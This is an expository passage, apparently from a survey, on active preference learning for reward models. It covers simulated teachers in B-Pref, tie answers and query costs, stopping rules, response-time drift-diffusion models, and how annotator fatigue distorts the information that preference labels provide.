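Researchers can test learning methods on less perfect users without recruiting anyone. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created an early benchmark for this, with two tasks about walking and two about using a robot arm. Simulated teachers compared short clips of behaviour. They all used the same true reward, but they answered in six different ways:

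| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always chooses the clip with the higher reward |
| Noisy | Follows the logit model, so it makes more errors on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the choice |
| Skipping | Refuses to compare two clips that both have low rewards |
| Equal | Marks clips with similar rewards as equally good |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

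Lee and colleagues found that two leading methods of the time learned fairly efficiently from correct labels but often did poorly with teachers that gave noisy or mistaken ones. In the hardest walking task, teachers that could skip a question or rate both options equal were more useful than the perfect teacher, which had to pick a winner every time.

Easier questions don't prevent the mistaken teacher's errors, which occur regardless of difficulty. If a person answers 10% of questions wrongly in this way, even a query with an obvious answer for each setting can provide at most 0.53 bits instead of 1. Asking again might correct these errors.

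None of the six teachers models fatigue. The mistaken teacher, for example, is as likely to err on its first answer as on its last. A later benchmark could raise the error rate from 5% to 15% over a session, or gradually increase the weight on the end of the clip to imitate a tired annotator's shortcut. This would test which learning methods cope with fatigue, but measuring how quickly fatigue sets in would still require data from people.

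Lee and colleagues also describe two ways to find queries about which a learned reward model is uncertain. One trains several models and looks for pairs on which their predictions differ. The other uses a single model and looks for pairs whose predicted answer is close to 50/50. The second method may select near-ties that the model already predicts correctly, and another answer about such a pair would improve the model little.

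### Choosing response pairs for language models

Some recent methods for language models choose pairs of responses that are nearly tied, which is close to the opposite of asking easy questions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that pairs with small differences in reward are the most ambiguous and therefore informative. This argument can hold when the predicted difference is small because the developer doesn't know which response people prefer, but it is weaker when the developer already knows that people find the responses about equally good.

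Authors don't always mean the same thing by an active method. *CoAct* (2026) compares its approach with rules it credits to Muldrew and others, including one that selects the pairs with the least certain predicted preference. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for a rule that selects the pairs with the largest predicted difference.

Oh and colleagues compared their version with random selection in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their software first chose the prompts for which the model's responses were most unpredictable, then chose the response pairs with the largest predicted difference. They tested four models of at most 7 billion parameters, using data on helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions. The labels came from reward models and larger language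 models.

Active selection did little or nothing to make the trained model's responses beat the original's more often, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did seem to prevent some failures. When the small model Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the reward models as judge, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random selection but hardly changed with active selection. A few collapsed runs caused this drop, and the differences were much smaller for stronger models.

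This result doesn't show that information gain would fail. Unpredictable responses mean that the model could write many different things, not that the developer is unsure which of them people would prefer. A large predicted difference doesn't measure uncertainty about people's preferences either.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) estimates model uncertainty separately, by training an ensemble of small reward models that share most of their network. The average of their scores is the predicted quality of a response, and the standard deviation measures how much the models disagree. Adding a multiple of this deviation to the average gives an optimistic score for each response, and subtracting it gives a pessimistic one.

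They compared several ways of using these scores. InfoMax selects the pair with the widest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic probabilities that one response is better. DeltaUCB, one of their own methods, selects the pair with the highest optimistic probability that one response is better. The table applies both methods, and a simple rule that uses only the entropy of the average prediction, to three invented pairs. The calculation adds and subtracts one standard deviation to get the optimistic and pessimistic probabilities.

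| Pair | Predicted difference | Standard deviation of each score | Entropy of average prediction | InfoMax | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known winner | 3 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Known near-tie | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Unknown winner | 0 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The entropy rule gives the same score to the known near-tie and the pair whose winner is unknown. InfoMax scores the pair with the unknown winner much higher. DeltaUCB also scores it higher than the near-tie, but gives an equally high score to the pair whose winner is known, even though a label for that pair would reveal little about preferences.

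Melikidze and colleagues then trained models on the data each method selected. The results are gains over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1. The downstream score averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instructions, truthfulness and general responses. DRTS, another of their methods, also looks for large differences in quality.

| Selection method | Gain in average downstream score | Gain in reward model's benchmark score |
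|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the downstream score and 0.02 in the reward model's score as significant. By that standard, InfoMax did worse than random selection on the downstream score and no better on the reward model's score. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB had better downstream scores than models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

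InfoMax may have done poorly because the pairs that best reduce uncertainty are not necessarily the best training examples. A developer may already know that one response is excellent and another is poor, but a language model can still learn from the contrast. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that pairs with a large difference in quality give a clearer training signal than pairs of similarly good responses.

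*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that the most useful examples in its classification experiments were those on which plausible models disagreed about the most likely label. This is a reason to choose a measure of uncertainty carefully, because many common measures also count disagreement that doesn't affect the label, such as when one model gives response A a 60% chance of winning and another gives it 95%. Such disagreement can still be useful in preference learning, because a reward model has to learn how much better one response is, as well as which one is better.

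Neither Oh and colleagues nor Melikidze and colleagues used people to label the pairs in their experiments. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a language model scored each response separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. The model doesn't get tired, and close comparisons take it no extra effort. People would probably find the large differences chosen by DRTS and DeltaUCB easier to judge, so these methods might do even better with human annotators, but this hasn't been tested.

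OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs of summaries and 65% of the time on the hardest, which gives a rough idea of how much difficulty could affect the information in a label. If every researcher had the same probability of choosing the more popular summary, that probability was about 89% for the easiest pairs and 77% for the hardest. For a developer who had no idea beforehand which summary was more popular, one label would then provide about 0.49 bits of information about it for the easiest pairs and 0.23 bits for the hardest.

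But developers can often guess which summary will win an easy pair. If they were already 90% sure, the label on the easy pair would provide only 0.19 bits, slightly less than the label on the hard pair. A rule for choosing which pairs to show human annotators therefore needs estimates of both how sure the developer already is and how reliably people can judge the pair. Developers could estimate that reliability by having annotators label some similar pairs twice.

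## Counting the cost of an answer and deciding when to stop

Choosing questions by information gain favours ones people can answer confidently, but it ignores the effort each answer takes. It also makes people pick a winner when they can't see a difference between the options. Researchers have tried to account for effort by letting people declare a tie, applying a penalty for each question, or using response times as extra evidence. They have tested these methods mostly on simulated people who behave the same way throughout a session.

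### Letting people declare a tie

Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" answer to queries with two options. Their formula builds on a 1977 model by Krishnan and has a threshold, δ, for the smallest difference a person can perceive. If the options have values uA and uB, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (uA − uB)))

Swapping A and B gives P(B), and the remaining probability belongs to the tie:

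P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

When δ is 0, nobody declares a tie and the formula becomes the ordinary logit model. Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1 in their main simulations, which gives these probabilities:

| Difference in value | Forced choice: better / worse | With the tie answer: better / about equal / worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 27% / 46% / 27% |
| 1 | 73% / 27% | 50% / 38% / 12% |
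| 2 | 88% / 12% | 73% / 22% / 5% |
| 3 | 95% / 5% | 88% / 10% / 2% |

In the first row, neither option is better. Wrong answers become rarer partly because people give fewer definite answers of any kind. At a difference of 1, the tie answer replaces 15 of every 27 wrong choices but also 23 of every 73 right ones. The remaining definite answers are right 81% of the time, compared with 73% without the tie option.

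In the simulations, offering a tie answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers and made learning faster. Bıyık and colleagues also ran a version in which the software ignored ties, to test whether they were informative. Using the ties sped up learning in the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks but made little difference in the abstract mathematical one. The tie answer also helped when each simulated user had a different threshold that the software had to learn, though results were better when the software already knew the threshold.

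They also say that the tie answer stops identical options from being the best possible query under volume removal. This is true when δ is 1, but not for every δ. When δ is ln 2 (about 0.69), two identical options give each of the three answers a probability of one third, and this even split gets the highest score possible for a query with three answers.

Participants in their user study had to pick a winner every time, so the study can't show how people would use a tie answer. A tired person might use it to avoid thinking. How much harm this does depends on what the software is meant to learn. In the earlier 95/5 query, a forced answer provides 0.71 bits about which of two equally likely settings of the weights is right. If 20% of answers become random clicks, the favoured option gets 86% of the choices (0.8 × 95% + 10%), and the gain falls to 0.42 bits.

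Suppose the same people declare a tie whenever they don't want to think. Ties are equally likely under both settings, so a lazy tie doesn't lead the software to favour the wrong one. With δ at 1, the query provides 0.76 bits when everyone answers properly and 0.61 bits when 20% of answers are lazy ties. For learning which option someone prefers, letting people declare a tie can therefore be better than forcing them to guess.

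Lazy ties do more harm when the software is learning how strong a preference is. Suppose it must estimate whether two movements differ in value by 3 or not at all. A tie has a 10% chance in the first case and 46% in the second, so one lazy tie multiplies the odds of "no difference" by more than four, and three multiply them by about 95. The software would then estimate that the user has little or no preference. If it is also learning δ, its estimates may instead imply that the user can't tell movements apart.

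In conjoint studies, Johnson and Orme's respondents chose "None" more often over time but didn't seem to use it to hurry. This is only a rough comparison with ties, because rejecting every product is different from finding two of them equal. A developer could check whether people use ties to save effort by including a few pairs with clear winners and counting how often people call them equal.

### Charging for each question

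Bıyık and colleagues also let each query have a cost, c(Q), so that its score becomes

score = information gain − c(Q)

The cost of an answer could reflect how long the person takes to give it, how hard the question is to interpret, or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The software asks the question with the highest score and stops when every score is negative.

The developer has to express the cost in bits. Suppose an annotator earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes per question, so each answer costs $1. If the developer would pay $2 for one bit of information, each answer costs the equivalent of 0.5 bits. A 95/5 query then scores 0.21 and is worth asking, while a 70/30 query, which provides 0.12 bits, is not.

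Bıyık and colleagues tested a cost meant to make queries easier to interpret:

c(Q) = ε − (largest difference in a feature) + (second-largest difference)

Here ε is a constant, and the differences are absolute values after the software has put all features on a common scale. If two movements of a car differ by 2.0 in speed and the next largest difference is 0.3, the cost is ε − 1.7. If they also differ by 1.8 in distance from the other car, the cost rises to ε − 0.2. The formula gives a lower cost to pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to compare. But comparing such pairs gives little direct information about trade-offs, such as how much closer to the other car the user would accept being in exchange for more speed.

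To set ε, Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users and found, for each one, the value that would have stopped the session when learning levelled off. They then tested the average of these values on 100 different simulated users. In all four tasks, the rule stopped near the point where total information gain minus total cost was highest. Results were similar when every query had the same cost.

These tests show that a cost tuned on one group of simulated users works for another group of the same kind. Because ε came from the learning curve and not from anyone's time or tiredness, it doesn't measure how much effort a question takes. The human participants answered a fixed 30 queries, so this work doesn't show whether people find the stopping point reasonable or the lower-cost questions easier.

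Subtracting a penalty for annotation time can also lead to the wrong choice of question when time is short. At the price above, the penalty is 0.25 bits a minute. A 95/5 query that takes two minutes scores 0.21, while a 70/30 query that takes 12 seconds scores 0.07. The software would choose the slow query, although the annotator could answer ten quick ones in the same time. If the ten covered separate unknowns, their total score would be about 0.69. Someone with a fixed amount of annotators' time should therefore compare information per minute, which is 0.36 bits for the slow query and 0.59 for the quick one.

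### Why stopping can be optimal

Bıyık and colleagues claim that stopping is optimal if and only if the best available score is negative. Their proof relies on information gain having diminishing returns, so a list of further questions can't provide more information than the sum of the questions' separate gains. If every question costs more than its separate gain, any list of them costs more than the information it provides. If some question has a score of zero or more, asking it doesn't lower the expected total.

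The first half of this proof works for a list of questions fixed in advance, but the software chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. It could plan to ask one question now and another only if the answer is surprising. Such a plan can be worthwhile even when each question on its own has a negative score.

A negative score is not always a reason to stop, as the earlier example of a surprising answer shows. When the software is already 95% sure of one setting, another 95/5 query is worth 0.17 bits, so at a cost of 0.2 bits its score is about −0.03 and the software stops under the rule. But there is a 9.5% chance of a surprise, after which the next query is worth 0.71 bits, or 0.514 after subtracting its cost. Asking once, and again only after a surprise, therefore has an expected value of −0.033 + 0.095 × 0.514, or about +0.015 bits, which is the small loss from stopping.

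### When the person changes during the session

For a list fixed in advance, the reasoning behind the rule still holds if fatigue makes questions take more effort to answer. If no question is worth the effort now, none will be worth it later, when each takes more. The reasoning also holds if fatigue makes some answers random, because random answers can only reduce the expected information.

However, the software has to account for the change. Suppose an answer is worth collecting only if it provides at least 0.5 bits. If a tired annotator starts answering 95/5 queries at random 20% of the time, the real gain falls to 0.42 bits and the session should end. Software that still uses an estimate of 0.71 bits would continue asking questions.

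Warm-up causes the opposite problem. Suppose a new annotator answers at random 20% of the time on the first five questions and never after that, and each question is a 95/5 query about a separate unknown. At a cost of 0.5 bits per answer, each of the first five questions scores −0.08, so the rule stops before the first one. But every question from the sixth onwards would score 0.21. Asking ten questions would therefore score about +0.65 in total, even after losing 0.42 on the first five.

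Practice can also make answers faster. In the commercial conjoint data, answer times fell to about a third of their starting level in the longest questionnaires. A stopping rule based on the time taken for the first answer could therefore end the questions too soon. A developer could ask a few practice questions before applying the rule, or estimate in advance the rate at which answers become faster and more consistent.

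Breaks raise a similar problem, because a tired annotator's best question may have a negative score now and a positive one after lunch. A negative score could therefore be a reason to pause instead of ending the job. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that waiting never makes a question more valuable.

Even when it makes sense to continue, choosing one question at a time ignores how much the current question will tire the person before the next one. Suppose two questions remain. For the first, a long comparison would provide 0.71 bits but leave the person tired enough to answer the next question at random 20% of the time. A short one would provide 0.60 bits and leave them fresh. The greedy rule picks the long comparison because it provides more bits immediately. But if the second question is a 95/5 query either way, starting with the long comparison provides 0.71 + 0.42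 = 1.13 bits in total, while starting with the short one provides 0.60 + 0.71 = 1.31.

A better measure of cost would include this damage. In the example, the long question should carry an extra cost of 0.30 bits for each later answer it affects, so its cost should be higher early in a session than near the end. To set this cost, a developer would need to know how much different questions tire people and how quickly people recover. Bıyık and colleagues suggest counting how many similar questions a person has already seen, which could account for past boredom but not for the fatigue a new question will cause.

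### What answer times can add

A choice shows which option someone prefers, while the time they take may show how strongly they prefer it. The drift-diffusion model gives one explanation. It assumes that a person comparing A and B accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary:

evidence at time t = u·t + random noise

Here u is the value of A minus the value of B. It sets the drift, which is the average speed at which evidence builds up. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches +a and B if it reaches −a. A wider boundary (a larger a) means the person waits for more evidence and takes longer to answer.

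For a standard version of the noise, the model gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = a · tanh(au) / u

The average time is a² when u is 0. The first formula is the logit model again, with a scale of 2a. In this model, a lower scale therefore results from deciding on less evidence.

If an analyst codes a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(au). Dividing it by the average decision time gives

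average choice / average decision time = u / a

Someone who consistently and quickly chooses A must have a strong preference relative to their boundary, which is the amount of evidence they need before answering. The analyst also has to subtract the time the person spent reading the options, because the model counts it separately from the decision.

Response times are most useful for easy questions. With a boundary of 1 and a difference in value, u, of 1, a person picks the better option 88% of the time. If the boundary is known, one timed answer then gives as much information about u as 1.8 untimed answers. When u is 3, the person picks the better option 99.8% of the time, and one timed answer is worth about 34 untimed ones. Untimed choices give little information here because nearly everyone chooses the same option whether the difference is large or very large. When u is 0, response time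 adds no information about it. If the model is right, software that records response times could ask easy questions without losing so much information about the strength of preferences.

### Fast and slow respondents in surveys

Marketing and environmental studies suggest that answer times are hard to interpret. Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen (2018), in *The link between response time and preference, variance and processing heterogeneity*, list a 2000 marketing paper by Haaijer, Kamakura and Wedel among the studies showing that response time is related to part-worths, noise and the accuracy of predictions. They also cite it as finding that people usually answer faster as a session goes on.

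Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen used an online survey of a Danish panel about different kinds of honey. They divided respondents into groups of about equal size by total time spent on the choice tasks, and their model let the groups differ in their preferences, the noise in their answers and whether they considered every option. They fitted 90 versions of the model and averaged the results, giving more weight to versions that fitted better.

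Slower respondents gave noisier answers on average, the opposite of what the researchers thought one might expect. The fastest respondents were the most likely to have considered all the options. Slower respondents were willing to pay less for some attributes and more for others. A long response time can mean that someone thought hard or that they were doing something else, such as watching television. In an earlier study of anglers, the same researchers found no good reason to exclude people just for answering too fast or too slowly.

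The drift-diffusion model can account for slow, noisy answers if slower people have weaker preferences. If they had the same preferences but a wider boundary, it would predict slow, consistent answers. The researchers used total times, partly to keep their results separate from learning and fatigue, so the study can't test what happens when one person speeds up.

Hess and Stathopoulos (2013), in *Linking response quality to survey engagement*, use time more cautiously. They argue that time is only a symptom of how engaged someone is, and that putting it directly into a choice model can cause bias because it may be related to other things the analyst can't see. Their model gives each respondent an unobserved level of engagement, α. This level predicts how long the person takes and how they answer questions about whether they understood the survey. It also determines their scale:

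scale = exp(τα)

The analyst estimates τ from the data. If τ were 0.5, someone one standard deviation more engaged than average would have a scale 1.65 times the average person's. Hess and Stathopoulos applied the model to 368 rail and bus commuters in the UK, who each answered ten tasks with three options. They found a strong link between the signs of engagement and the choices, and considered the resulting estimates more reasonable.

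Each respondent in their model has one level of engagement for the whole survey. To study fatigue, an analyst could let that level change from task to task and use the time spent on each task as one indicator of engagement.

### Answer times in reward learning

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the ratio of average choice to average decision time to find a person's favourite option within a limited time. The software repeatedly asks the person to choose between two options, estimates their preference weights from the ratios and discards the options that seem worst.

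The researchers started from three data sets in which people chose between foods:

| Data set | People | Choices per person |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of food gambles | 42 | 60 to 200 |
| One snack against a fixed reference snack | 31 | About 170 |
| Pairs of snacks | 39 | 49 to 100 |

The tests used choices and response times simulated from a drift-diffusion model fitted to each person. Software that used both found the best option more often than software that used choices alone. The strategy of asking about close pairs, meaning options the person values almost equally, did worst. Close pairs take longer to answer, and the software has to know someone's preferences fairly well before it can find them.

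The settings for these simulations came from real people, but the software was never used to question those people. The simulated people kept the same boundary throughout, so they could not show the kind of fatigue that would cause trouble. The paper warns that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourced work because workers' attention varies, and it suggests eye-tracking to filter out inattentive answers.

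Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the method to reward models built from neural networks. A network rarely sees the same pair twice, so it has to predict the average time for each pair, and errors in that prediction could distort the reward. They avoid most of this distortion by minimising the average of

(y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

Here y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the observed time, t is the predicted time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the difference in reward, and r is the estimate to improve. The predicted time appears in two places with opposite effects, so a small mistake in t nearly cancels out when r₀ and r are close to the truth.

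Sawarni and colleagues tested this on Pick-a-Pic, a data set of about 500,000 computer-generated images. They treated an existing reward model as the truth and generated choices and response times with a drift-diffusion model. The new method learned the rewards more accurately than one using choices alone and led to better decisions. In another simulation with 2,000 pairs, they varied the boundary and assumed the analyst didn't know it. Adding response times reduced the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 at a boundary of 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 at a boundary of 2.5. Regret, the value lost by choosing with the learned reward instead of the true one, fell less, by 15% and 18%.

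Not knowing the boundary does little harm here because each simulation used the same boundary for every answer. The software therefore learns every reward divided by the same number, which leaves the order of the rewards unchanged. When annotators have different boundaries, or one annotator's boundary changes, the software divides different answers by different numbers.

### When a tired person hurries

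A tired annotator may decide on less evidence to finish sooner. The table shows what happens if the annotator's boundary falls from 1 to 0.5 while the difference in value between two options stays at 1. Decision times are in the model's units.

| | Fresh | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of picking the better option | 88% | 73% |
| Average choice | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Average decision time | 0.76 | 0.23 |
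| Strength estimated from choices and times (u/a) | 1 | 2 |
| Strength estimated from choices alone (2au) | 2 | 1 |

The tired person makes more than twice as many mistakes, yet the estimate based on response times makes their preference look twice as strong. The estimate based on choices alone makes it look half as strong. The first error is more dangerous because software would treat careless answers as especially confident ones.

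Differences between people cause the same problem. In the food-gamble data from 2024, the estimated boundaries ranged from 0.715 to 2.467. If the least and most cautious people had the same preferences, the ratio would make the least cautious person's preferences look about 3.5 times as strong. Pooling their answers without adjusting for this would give the least cautious person extra weight.

Combining the two estimates removes the boundary. A formula by Xiang Chiong and others, also tested in the 2024 paper, amounts to multiplying u/a by 2au, halving the result and taking the square root. In the table, this gives 1 for both the fresh and the tired person. The formula performed well less consistently than the simple ratio in the simulations, but those simulations kept each person's boundary constant, so they did not test this advantage.

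A developer can also use the same two estimates to track the boundary. Dividing 2au by twice u/a and taking the square root gives a, which is 1 for the fresh person and 0.5 for the tired one. With enough repeated pairs, the developer could compare the first and last hours of a session and see whether annotators had become less careful. This would help separate fatigue from practice, because both can make people faster.

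It would work only for fatigue that narrows the boundary. A tired person might instead take in evidence more slowly, which lowers the drift. If the drift halves and the boundary stays at 1, they still pick the better option 73% of the time, but their average decision takes 0.92 instead of 0.76. Both estimates make the preference look half as strong. An analyst who knew only that accuracy had fallen to 73% couldn't tell which change had occurred. Decision times would help distinguish them, because a narrower boundary shortens decisions and a lower drift lengthens them.

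Reading time is another obstacle in annotation. In the three food data sets, the model's average estimates of the time before a decision begins are roughly 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. An annotator comparing two long replies may read for several minutes and start deciding before reaching the end. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time before a decision begins may depend on the text. Small errors in estimating it have little effect on their method, but if an annotator starts to skim, the estimate could be off by minutes.

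To avoid comparing response times across annotators, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) groups answers by annotator, session or type of text, and treats faster answers within each group as signs of stronger preferences. Only the order of the times matters, so an annotator who is always twice as slow as another causes no problem. In simulations that gave each group a different speed, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a standard reward model to do equally well. When training a language-model reward, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators instead of response time.

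A long session can still mix fresh and tired answers in one group. In the example above, a fresh annotator takes 0.76 on average to choose between options that differ by 1, while a tired annotator takes 0.25 to choose between identical options. Ranking these answers by speed would make the tie look like the stronger preference. A developer could divide each session into short blocks, but each block would then contain fewer answers to compare. If a block has only one answer, its time provides no information because there is nothing to compare it with.

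### Putting fatigue into the selection rule

Few methods so far seem to account for tiredness when choosing a question. Mortágua's system comes closest, but its annotators were simulated, and it matches people to items instead of deciding how demanding a person's next preference question should be.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) argues that asking for extra kinds of feedback can speed up learning but makes people think harder. It therefore leaves the question as it is and changes the formula that predicts the answer, a change it says works with any active learning method. This avoids adding effort to each question, but it doesn't measure how effort accumulates over many questions.

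*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) measured workload in people who taught a robot either by answering preference queries or by physically moving it through the task. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average for queries and 31.7 for demonstrations, and the overall workload was also lower for queries. The researchers found no evidence that queries required more mental work. The main experiment had 12 participants and examined what the robot had learned after ten queries, so the study is too small and its sessions too short to provide much evidence about fatigue. Because it compared queries with demonstrations, it also can't show whether one way of choosing queries tires people less than another.

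The information-gain method could allow for a user who changes over the course of the questions. A developer could let the scale drift from one question to the next and estimate it with repeated questions, instead of learning one constant scale or tie threshold for each user. The calculation would be slow, because the exact version requires a separate set of sampled weights for every sampled value of the threshold or scale. Bıyık and colleagues suggest a faster approximation for learning the weights and the threshold or scale together, but it uses some questions to learn the threshold or scale instead of what the user wants.
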